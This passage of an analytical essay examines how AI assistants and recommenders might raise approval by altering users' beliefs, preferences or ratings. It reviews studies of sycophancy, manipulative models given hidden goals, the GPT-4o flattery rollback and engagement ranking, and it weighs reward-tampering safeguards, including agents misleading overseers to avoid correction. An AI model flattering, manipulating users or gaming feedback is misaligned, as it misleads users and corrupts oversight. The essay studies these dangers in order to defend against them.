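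Dafoe and colleagues suggest asking placebo questions about things the information should not affect. If the correction changes a user's answers about side effects, the investigator knows that it did more than lower p. In their experiments, asking people in general terms to keep everything else the same did not work. Specifying background details, such as the supplement's safety record, helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. An investigator can also deliver the correction in different ways, perhaps as a laboratory report for some users and as advice from a pharmacist for others. If both versions give the same estimate of v, that estimate is less likely to be the result of one particular wording.

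Warnings about manipulation raise the same difficulty. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested notices that disclosed an AI agent's manipulative tactics during a conversation. On a 100-point scale, participants who saw no notices moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, while those who saw the notices moved 3.3 points. The two groups did not differ in how confident they were in their final beliefs. The result is promising for a safeguard, but it doesn't show what the notices changed. They may have led people to discount particular claims or to distrust the agent altogether. Some participants may also have been reluctant to report a change of mind after reading that the agent had tried to manipulate them.

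People may also misread the message. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how strongly they believed or agreed with statements, then asked again after showing them an AI response. In 19.3% of cases, people moved away from the position the response supported. They moved away from the position they thought it supported in only 12.2% of cases, which suggests that many people who seemed to resist the AI had misunderstood it. An investigator who corrects p should therefore ask what the user took the correction to mean before asking whether they believe it.

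### Paying people for accurate beliefs

Stated beliefs can be biased too, just as ratings can. A user who feels loyal to the assistant might say the supplement has a 60% chance of working while privately thinking it has a 30% chance. The investigator would then see high approval and a high stated belief, and diagnose belief tampering. Purchases would still be at 27%, which contradicts that diagnosis.

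Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, each favouring their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", sharply reduced the gap. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people giving answers they didn't believe.

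The payment needs a formula that makes honesty the best policy. One option is to pay

1 − (r − x)²

dollars, where r is the probability that the user reports and x is 1 if the supplement works for them and 0 if it doesn't. A user who privately believes p = 0.3 expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 0.3 and 70 cents by reporting 0.6. The bonuses that Wen and colleagues paid for full confidence had the opposite effect.

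If the stated belief falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when payment begins, part of the original 0.6 was probably politeness. But money also makes people think harder, and they may try to guess which answer the researchers will count as correct. The paid answer is therefore not a reliable measure of what the user believed when they rated the assistant.

Paying people for accuracy also requires a fact that someone can check. Nobody can check whether v is 10 or 20, so investigators have to infer it from choices. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants used the same slider to report how likely a factual claim was to be true and how much they agreed with an opinion. They could earn a bonus for accuracy on the factual claims, but not on the opinions. Agreement with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0% for facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% for opinions. These increases are almost the same size, but the first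 is a change in paid beliefs about facts and the second is a change in unpaid attitudes. The AI's factual answers were also always correct, so people learning the truth accounted for much of the first increase.

### When researchers measure a belief without changing it

Changing one belief without changing anything else is hard, so many researchers only measure the belief. In a typical mediation analysis, they randomly assign people to see a message or not, record each person's belief and rating, and calculate how much of the message's effect on ratings goes through the belief. Random assignment makes the estimate of the message's overall effect trustworthy, but not the estimate of the belief's effect on ratings, because people were not randomly assigned to their beliefs.

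Suppose the glowing message puts half of its readers in a good mood. They end up with p = 0.4 and b = 2, while the others stay at p = 0.3 and b = 0. With v = 10 and c = 4, the cheerful readers have a total of 2 and the others −1. An analyst who looks only at p and the ratings sees a difference of 0.1 in belief alongside a difference of 3 in the total, and concludes that v is 30 instead of 10. The analyst has attributed all 3 points to belief, which accounts for only 1 of them.

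Bullock, Green and Ha warned psychologists about these problems in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism? (Don't Expect an Easy Answer)* (2010). They recommend experiments that change the intermediate variable directly, but say that even these can mislead, partly because people respond differently. Suppose the message raises p by 0.4 in the half of users who do not care about energy (v = 0) and leaves p unchanged in the half who care a great deal (v = 20). The change in belief raises nobody's net value, because the users whose beliefs changed do not value the benefit. But p rises by 0.2 on average and the average v is 10, so multiplying the averages gives an apparent gain of 2 in net value from belief.

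This mistake is possible even if one well-run experiment correctly shows that the message raises p and another correctly shows that p affects purchases. Eronen makes a related point, that researchers can usually hold other causes constant only across groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about a single person. A study might show that an assistant mostly works through beliefs without showing that it did so with a particular user.

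### Beliefs about films and the decision to watch them

The MovieLens experiments come closer than most to the full procedure because they measure people's beliefs before people choose. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed about 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation website, for six months. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into a control group, an "exposure-only" group and a recommendation group. In regular surveys, users looked at posters of films from the last two groups, stated the rating they expected to give each one, and said how sure they were. The site's top recommendations came only from the recommendation group.

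Any belief survey draws attention to what it asks about, and the exposure-only films make it possible to separate this effect from the effect of recommendations. In the comparison with the best-dated viewing records, users saw 1.2% of the control films. Exposure through the survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added a further 1.8. A cruder measure, based only on when users rated a film, put the two increases at 1.1 and 1.3 points.

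The evidence about beliefs is weaker. On average, a recommendation did not significantly reduce users' uncertainty or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did have an effect when users had been unsure. For the films they had been most unsure about, a recommendation lowered uncertainty by an estimated 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and brought the expected rating an estimated 0.055 stars closer to the prediction.

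Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work partly by informing people, but the measured changes in belief are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. One more star of expected quality was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of watching, and moving from the greatest uncertainty to the least with an increase of about 3 points. At those rates, the changes in belief would raise the chance of watching by only about 0.1 points, even for the films where beliefs changed most. The true contribution may be greater, because the researchers could ask again only about films that people still hadn't watched, so they missed many of the users whom a recommendation had convinced. Some of the remaining effect may come from convenience, or from seeing the film repeatedly on the homepage.

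An expected rating also differs from p. It is a person's prediction of how much they will enjoy a film, so it depends on both their beliefs about the film and their tastes. If recommendations gradually made someone fonder of thrillers, they would expect to rate thrillers higher even if they had learned nothing about any particular film.

A shift in expected ratings might also reflect a reporting bias. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021), the plan for the experiment, cites earlier evidence that showing people a predicted rating can raise or lower the rating they give to a film they have already seen. The plan therefore treats a fall in uncertainty as better evidence that people learned something. By that standard, the average result does not support the informational explanation, and the evidence for it comes from the films that users were unsure about.

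Collecting beliefs on a working website proved difficult. In *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) replaced the survey with an optional row of films on the homepage. Between March 2023 and May 2024 the site made about 3 million requests for beliefs and received 28,457, fewer than one per hundred requests. Of roughly 22,000 users, 19,182 never answered. Those who did gave sensible answers, in that they were surer about popular films and more likely to watch films they expected to like. But for the average user, fewer than a tenth of the recorded beliefs were about films the site also recommended to them. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge that the data is weakest on how recommendations change beliefs, which is what someone investigating tampering would most want to know.

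### Conviction, intentions and ratings after flattery

Flattery is a harder case than film recommendations because it could plausibly affect beliefs, wants and ratings at once. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured something close to each. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows the difference endorsement made on seven-point scales.

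| What participants rated | Closest variable | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they were in the right | Evaluative belief | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Want | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | Feedback | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | Stated intention | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People's conviction that they were right, their willingness to apologise and their rating of the response all changed, so the results don't point to a single route. People may have liked the response because it convinced them they were right. They may have enjoyed the praise and rated the response highly without thinking further. They may also have wanted to avoid apologising, and then become convinced that no apology was due. They answered all the questions after the conversation, so their answers don't show what changed first.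 An experiment could separate some of these explanations by changing people's conviction in another way, perhaps by showing them the commenters' verdicts, and then checking whether their willingness to apologise and their rating of the response also changed.

The conviction of being in the right is also hard to classify, as evaluative beliefs generally are. In the transcripts, endorsing responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants may have paid less attention to that person's feelings as a result, without forming any false belief about them. Dietrich and List would count that shift in attention as a change of preference.

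A further experiment, with 801 people, did separate ratings from influence. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the response and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People rated the supposedly human response 0.64 points higher in quality. Yet the label had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and endorsement swayed both groups to a similar degree. So feedback can change considerably without a change in the judgement under discussion. The label also changed people's beliefs about who wrote the response, and they may have sincerely thought it better for that reason, so the difference in ratings is not quite a pure reporting bias.

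The experiments had no neutral response for comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral responses as tacit approval. The figures therefore compare endorsement with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence and ratings. Participants also gave up no money and made no effort beyond the study. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but writing one for a study is much easier than apologising in person.

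### Stated preferences and money

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did ask people to give something up. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

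Participants in the health study saw two fictitious food supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects, and one milder but safer. They stated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation or the cards. They could then give up some or all of a cash bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen, and could consult a health adviser about it. No trial existed, but participants learned this only afterwards, so the choice tested their willingness to pay as long as they believed the offer.

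The model with manipulative instructions made people more likely to switch to the product it promoted than the cards or the other model did. But the three groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to give up money or consult the adviser. In the investment study, by contrast, people who talked to either model were more willing than the control group to stake extra money on their chosen plan.

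The health results don't show that participants exaggerated their preferences, even though they look like the last row of the supplement table, where ratings rise and purchases do not. Someone can sincerely switch from one supplement to the other without wanting either enough to pay for it. Participants were also offered a paid trial of whichever product they had chosen, so both those who resisted the model and those who followed it could pay. The number of people who paid would therefore not show whether the model had changed which product they were willing to pay for.

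Akbulut and colleagues define "belief change" to include changes in preference, so their results distinguish what people said from what they did, but not p from v. A participant who switched to the stronger supplement may have come to think side effects were unlikely, or may have stopped minding them. Asking participants to estimate the chance of side effects before and after the conversation would have tested the first explanation. To test the second, the researchers could have asked which product participants would choose given a stated, fixed chance of side effects. Giving everyone the same opportunity to buy either product, or neither, would then have shown whether the new preference was strong enough that they would pay for it.

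## Assigning a route from the records of deployed systems

Someone who investigates a system after its release usually has only what the company stored, such as conversations, clicks, ratings and return visits. Nobody asked the users what they believed or wanted before they used the system, and it is too late to ask now.

Conversations narrow the possibilities. If the assistant in the supplement example never mentioned the evidence, an inflated p becomes less likely, and if it asked for five stars, b becomes a more likely explanation. But a transcript doesn't record how a message affected the user, so anyone reading it has to guess from what the user typed next.

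It is also easy to confuse three questions: whether people changed, whether the system caused the change, and whether training rewarded the system for causing it. Suppose half of the assistant's users put the purchase at −1 and half at 2. They approve 27% and 88% of the time, so the log shows about 57% approval. If the less keen half leave, approval rises to 88% although nobody has changed. If users did change, a magazine article about fatigue, rather than the assistant, may have doubled v. And if the assistant did double v, its developers may have trained it only on answers written by experts, so users' approval never affected its reward.

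To show that people changed, researchers need repeated measurements of the same people. They need a comparison group to show that the system caused the change, and documents about the training to show that training rewarded it. Only the question about training concerns an incentive. An observed effect doesn't establish that the incentive existed, and proof that a company rewarded approval doesn't establish that the system affected anyone.

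### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they would like to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

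OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports results from training the same model without the ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

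User approval also influenced the decision to launch the model. OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation had described a similar danger in recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning can favour manipulative strategies that raise profits, even if each round of training pursues only a short-term measure.

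So there is fairly good evidence that approval affected both the training and the decision to launch. There is much less about the people who approved. Take a user who describes a weak business plan, hears that it is brilliant, and clicks thumbs-up. Several explanations fit:

- The user now believes that the plan will succeed, which would be a changed belief.
- The user sees through the praise but gives a good rating out of politeness, which would be a reporting bias.
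- The user used to prefer blunt criticism and has come to want praise, which would be a changed preference.
- The user has always liked praise, and gave an honest rating to a pleasant conversation.

The last explanation involves no change in the user. Training would have exploited a flaw in thumbs-up ratings as a measure of good advice, which is closer to reward gaming than to tampering with a person. One could still call the user's pleasure a reporting bias if OpenAI wanted users to rate only the advice, but a thumbs-up button doesn't indicate whether to rate the advice or the pleasure it gave.

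A newly acquired taste for flattery seems the least likely explanation for the April update's ratings, because most users had the update for only about three days. But users could have acquired that taste from earlier versions over many months, and OpenAI's accounts include no measurements that would show whether they did.

The timing of feedback also makes a route hard to assign. OpenAI describes scoring each new answer against its reward signals during training. If the signal from ratings came from an automatic scorer fitted to past data, as it probably did, then the people whose judgements shaped the update had been reading earlier models' answers. Users who met the sycophantic version in late April could not have influenced its training, and their ratings could only have affected later versions. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment likewise could not have influenced the training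 of the models they judged. To claim tampering, an analyst has to trace the influence of one version's answers through its users to the reward for the next version.

OpenAI probably holds records that would help assign a route. Some users ask for something they can soon check, such as a piece of code. If a user approved a flattering answer and came back to complain when the code failed, they had probably believed the answer. A user who approved out of politeness would have had less reason to be surprised by the failure.

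If OpenAI chose the A/B test users at random, the test could help show whether longer exposure to flattery creates a taste for it. The test users used the sycophantic model before everyone else did, and after OpenAI withdrew it, everyone had the same older version. If longer exposure has this effect, the test users should have rated the older version lower than other users did. The difference would have to last, because a brief drop in ratings might only reflect the contrast with the model they had just been using.

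### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sorted a far larger set of records into classes that at first look like the three routes. They used 1,499,397 conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. They considered a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower.

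One language model screened out conversations with little relevance, leaving 110,233. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers compared its ratings with human labels for 50 conversations. The ratings matched the labels 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, though the second standard is lenient on a four-level scale. A separate check found that screening had removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

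| Class | What the classifier rates | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms, or fails to correct, false or unsupported claims | 0.076% | 0.048% | Belief |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Evaluative belief or preference |
| Action distortion | The user hands value-laden decisions or messages to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | None |

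The signs in the fourth column include users acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They appeared in roughly 720 conversations for reality distortion and 270 for action distortion. These counts are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and say so. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software.

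The classes overlap by design. When a user asks "Should I do X?" about a moral matter, the classifier is instructed to record both a value judgement and an action. Advising someone to take a job because they said they value stability counts only as action distortion. Advising them to take it because it pays more also counts as value judgement distortion, unless they said pay was a priority. The headline rates cover each class separately, so adding them up would count some conversations twice.

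Reality distortion comes closest to belief tampering, but it most often happened through agreement with what users already thought, and rarely through outright fabrication. A user who arrives convinced that the neighbours are spying and leaves just as convinced has been helped badly, but their belief hasn't changed. The evidence that beliefs changed is stronger where users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and then confronted people or ended relationships.

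The match with preference tampering is poorer. The classifier treats "You're a narcissist" as a factual claim and "You're selfish" as a value judgement, but a user who accepts the second statement has gained an evaluative belief, which might or might not change what they want. Much of the value-judgement class also concerns delegation, and a user can repeatedly ask an AI whether they are a good person without their values changing. Sharma and colleagues reserve the word "values" for deep principles that hold across situations, so an assistant that doubled a user's desire for more energy might not be counted in this class.

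Action distortion does not identify one of the three routes, because it describes what people did rather than what changed in them. A user who sends a break-up message written by Claude may have the same beliefs and preferences as before. None of the classes covers reporting bias, so a plea for a five-star rating would go unrecorded.

### Ratings of the disempowering conversations

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential in any of the three classes had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

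Misled users may have been satisfied because they didn't know they had been misled. In that case, their false beliefs would have led to their approval. But people may also give high ratings to an AI that agrees with them, whether or not it changes their minds, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer. The low ratings for regretted actions are weak evidence, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used to identify those actions. The result for adopted value judgements is even weaker evidence, because the researchers had found no genuine examples on which to check the classifier for those judgements.

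The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. The trend doesn't show that any individual changed, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed, more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings, or users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

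Their study is unusual in testing separately whether reward favours disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and kept the one that scored highest with a preference model, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should have been chosen more often as the number of candidates grew, but their share of the chosen answers barely changed.

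This preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, therefore didn't strongly reward disempowerment, even though users' raw ratings tended to favor it. But the model didn't discourage disempowerment either. In one example, both answers told a parent to keep the television off during a toddler's tantrum. The preference model scored the answer that issued firm orders above the one that added that parents know their own child best. The grading was noisy and the prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the test could have missed a weak incentive.

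Better records would cover the same people across many conversations, which Sharma and colleagues recommend along with interviews and randomised trials. Asking a random sample of users how sure they are of a claim, before and after they discuss it with Claude, would show whether their beliefs changed. Randomly assigning some of them a less agreeable version of Claude would show whether agreement caused the change and the higher ratings.

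### Twitter's engagement ranking

In recommender systems, the recorded feedback is mostly behaviour. Twitter (now X), for example, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the resulting ranking with what users said they wanted to see.

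In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. Because everyone judged both sets, differences between people can't explain the results. The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

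| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Strength of political leaning | | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

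Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, but survey participants wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological ranking. Both engagement and survey answers can misrepresent what people prefer. People may reply to an angry tweet they would rather not have seen, and some people who enjoy a political quarrel don't like to admit it. The extra time and the survey answers also came from different studies, so comparing them doesn't show that the same people lingered over the tweets they said they didn't want.

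The audit gives good evidence that the ranking selected angrier tweets than users would have seen that day in a feed based only on whom they followed. It also gives some evidence of a brief effect on readers, who said after each tweet whether it made them feel better or worse about the other side, but no evidence of a lasting effect. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

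A change in preferences would be particularly hard to see in this design. Each participant judged both sets of tweets with the tastes they had that day. If years on Twitter had made someone fonder of partisan quarrels, they would score such tweets higher in both sets, and the comparison would not show how they came to like them. The ranking also influences the chronological set, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

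Whether Twitter's system had an incentive to change people's lasting tastes depends on the period over which it optimised. A system that ranks tweets by predicted engagement does better when a tweet makes a reader angry enough to reply, so it can raise engagement by changing the reader's mood. A lasting taste for quarrels raises engagement only in later sessions, so the system would have an incentive to create one only if its objective, or the company's repeated retuning, took later engagement into account. Outsiders could not examine this properly. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that Twitter had published parts of its code without the weights, the learned numbers that determine how its models behave. They also noted that companies have little reason to help anyone demonstrate manipulation.

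To decide between the routes, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two rankings for several months and have everyone rate the same tweets before and after. Factual questions about the other side, such as how many of its supporters hold some extreme view, would help separate new beliefs from new tastes. Researchers could then check Twitter's internal logs to see whether people whose beliefs or tastes changed later engaged more, and its training records to see whether the system received any credit for that.

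### Wording an analyst can defend

Sometimes the records favour one route without settling the matter, and an analyst can say how strongly. Suppose the three routes in the supplement example start out equally likely, and the transcript turns out to contain an overstated claim about the evidence. If such claims appear in 80% of cases where the belief changed and in 20% of the others, the chance that the belief changed is

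0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

It would be fair to call this "probably belief tampering", but leaving out "probably" would overstate the evidence. The 80% and 20% are invented figures, and real ones would have to come from tests on people. The calculation also ignores the possibility that several things changed at once.

For the three cases above, no such figures exist, and the wording has to leave the route open:

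- **GPT-4o:** "OpenAI added users' ratings to the model's reward, and the updated model was more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the ratings contributed. Its accounts do not show whether users believed the flattery, merely enjoyed it, or came to want more of it."
- **Claude:** "Conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality received better ratings than average, and some users appear to have adopted false beliefs. It is unknown whether those beliefs caused the better ratings. One preference model did not strongly reward such answers in an artificial test."
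- **Twitter:** "Compared with a chronological timeline, the engagement ranking selected angrier tweets, and readers felt somewhat worse about their political opponents immediately after reading them. The audit did not test for lasting changes in belief or preference, or for an incentive to produce them."

None of these statements uses the word "tampering". If OpenAI's explanation is right, the GPT-4o case could defensibly be called "feedback tampering" in the broad sense, because agreeable answers earned ratings in a way that OpenAI did not intend, and those ratings entered the reward. An analyst who uses the term should say that it is meant broadly and that the route is unknown. Applying the term to Twitter would also require evidence of what the company intended, since it plainly wanted engagement and may have known what kind of tweets produced it.

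Even "influenced users by an unknown route" can be too strong, because it implies that the users changed. People who have always enjoyed praise may have rated the flattering GPT-4o highly without changing. It is safer to say that the model won approval in a way its developers did not intend.

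## Choosing a safeguard when the route is uncertain

Suppose the supplement assistant's approval has risen to 88%, and its developers can't tell why from the records but have to change something before the next release. Most proposed safeguards protect only one part of the path from the assistant's message to its reward. To choose one, the developers therefore have to guess which route raised the approval, and they need to know what happens if they guess wrong.

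### Protecting the reward function

In the 2021 revision of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna analyse several designs that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function. Their analysis is based on a fixed intended reward function, so the designs don't guard against changes in the people themselves.

In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

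R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

where S_t is the state of the world at step t, m is the last step, and Θ_k is the setting of the reward function at step k. A standard agent scores each state with whatever setting is in force by then, so it can gain by changing the setting.

Users may still correct the function while the agent is acting, and the agent can plan for this or ignore it. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, an agent that plans for corrections avoids the user, keeps its faulty setting and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current setting will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles that change the setting. It gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

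Hofstätter considers how these designs behave when people's beliefs can also change. If the AI that runs a company plans for corrections, it has a reason to mislead shareholders about emissions, because accurate data would lead them to change its goal. An AI that ignores future corrections has no such incentive, though Hofstätter expects it to behave erratically when its goal changes. In the closing summary, Hofstätter writes that the AI that ignores corrections has a motive to preserve people's beliefs, but the analysis supports this only for the AI that plans for them.

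Whether freezing the current reward function protects the supplement assistant's user depends on what the function scores. If it gives one point for each thumbs-up, freezing it doesn't help, because inflating p, doubling v and begging for stars all earn 88% under the original rule. Developers could instead freeze an estimate of the user's values, v = 10 and c = 4, and score the purchase using the p that the evidence supports. The purchase would then score −1, and no change in the user could raise that score. But the estimate has to come from feedback the user gave before the assistant influenced them, and the score would stay at −1 even if the user later had good reasons to value energy more.

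In direct learning, the agent has no implemented function. It tries to satisfy the intended function, which it does not know, and treats the user's feedback as evidence about it. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's only incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. An assistant that knew its request for five stars added 3 to b would subtract the 3, so it would gain nothing by asking. Direct learning is therefore a suitable safeguard against narrow feedback tampering. However, it depends on the designers' account of how people give feedback, and the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. An incentive to learn more can also lead to harm, for example if the agent interrogates the user forcefully.

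Direct learning is one of the weakest designs if the intended function can change. An assistant that maximises whatever the user wants at the time can double v. The purchase is then worth 2 by the user's new standards, and the assistant gets that 2 without corrupting any record. If developers mistook a changed preference for a reporting bias and installed direct learning to correct it, the assistant would still have an incentive to change the user's preferences.

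A third design uses a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed policy the designers consider safe. In the grid world, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would then have rewarded diamonds. For the supplement, the safe policy could send the plain message. The user would then have v = 10, p = 0.3 and b = 0, so the purchase scores −1 whatever the assistant actually says. In principle, this design protects against tampering by all three routes.

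The prediction is the difficult part because, as Hofstätter points out, it requires a model of how people's beliefs change, and training that model could mean exposing people to the manipulation it is meant to prevent. Hofstätter also argues that designers who knew which questions were safe could ask them without involving the agent. That may be true of a short questionnaire, but the argument is less convincing when the useful questions depend on what the user has just said.

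A counterfactual function also doesn't account for good reasons to change one's mind. A sceptical user might have v = 20 and p = 0.1 when the evidence supports p = 0.3. Accurate information would raise the net value of the purchase from −2 to 2. If the safe policy never supplies that information, the assistant gets no credit for recommending a purchase the informed user would want.

Hofstätter concludes that most of these remedies may still leave an incentive for belief tampering. The argument is an informal sketch without experiments, and it relies on paths in diagrams, which can show only that an incentive is possible. It is still a good reason not to assume that preventing reward tampering also protects people's beliefs.

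### Withholding credit for changes in the person

Path-specific objectives directly address the agent's influence on the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines delicate state as any part of the environment, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. Training rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate the reward, developers set the delicate variable to the value it would have had under some default action and let everything else respond to what the agent did.

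If the developers of the supplement assistant treat v as delicate, they calculate the assistant's reward as σ(10·p − c + b), even if v has changed. If they treat the overall want W as delicate, they hold it at −1 and calculate σ(−1 + b). They could also hold p, v and b at their starting values and let only the cost c vary. The table compares these choices and includes two honest ways to earn approval: reporting a new trial that justifies p = 0.6, and finding a seller whose lower price reduces c to 1.

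| What the assistant does | Actual approval | Reward with v held | Reward with W held | Reward with p, v and b held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the plain message | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Overstates the evidence | 88% | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| Doubles v | 88% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Flatters the user into a better rating (b = 3) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| Reports the new trial accurately | 88% | 88% | 27% | 27% |
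| Finds the cheaper seller | 88% | 88% | 27% | 88% |

Holding v at its baseline works if the assistant was changing preferences, but if it was inflating a belief, this does nothing and approval stays at 88%. Even a correct diagnosis may stop being correct, because an assistant that can no longer gain reward by doubling v can get the same reward by overstating the evidence.

Holding W at its baseline is a poor safeguard, even though W covers beliefs and preferences together. True information and a real bargain then earn no more than silence, while flattery still earns 88%, so training would encourage the assistant to flatter rather than to be useful. Holding all three variables at their baselines stops the flattery but still gives no credit for accurate news. It also requires separate estimates of p, v and b, which developers who don't know the route are unlikely to have.

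If a safeguard keeps the assistant from being rewarded for a change in the user, it also keeps the assistant from being penalized for one. Suppose a pushy message convinces the user that p = 0.6 but puts them off the idea of having more energy, so that v falls to zero. Their actual approval is σ(−4), or about 2%. With v held at 10, the assistant's reward is still 88%, so training would not discourage the message.

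The method also assumes what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that the delicate state is robust to actions that don't aim to change it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. An agent trained with v held at 10 isn't trying to change v or to keep it constant. If ordinary cheerful talk about energy is enough to double v, users' preferences will change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions, but they say that proving a system stable remains an open challenge.

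Hofstätter doubts that beliefs can be divided neatly enough for the method to work. Holding one belief fixed doesn't help much if the person infers it from ten others that the system may still change.

A penalty on induced preference shift is meant to keep preferences where they were. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed one for recommender systems in 2022. They say the work used interaction histories to estimate users' preferences and how those preferences change, in simulations that assumed a known relation between preferences and choices. With real users, that relation would not be given.

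A simple version for the supplement assistant is

reward = approval − 0.1 × |v − 10|

Doubling v now earns 0.88 − 1 = −0.12, which is less than the 0.27 the plain message earns. Overstating the evidence and begging for stars still earn 0.88, so a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as before.

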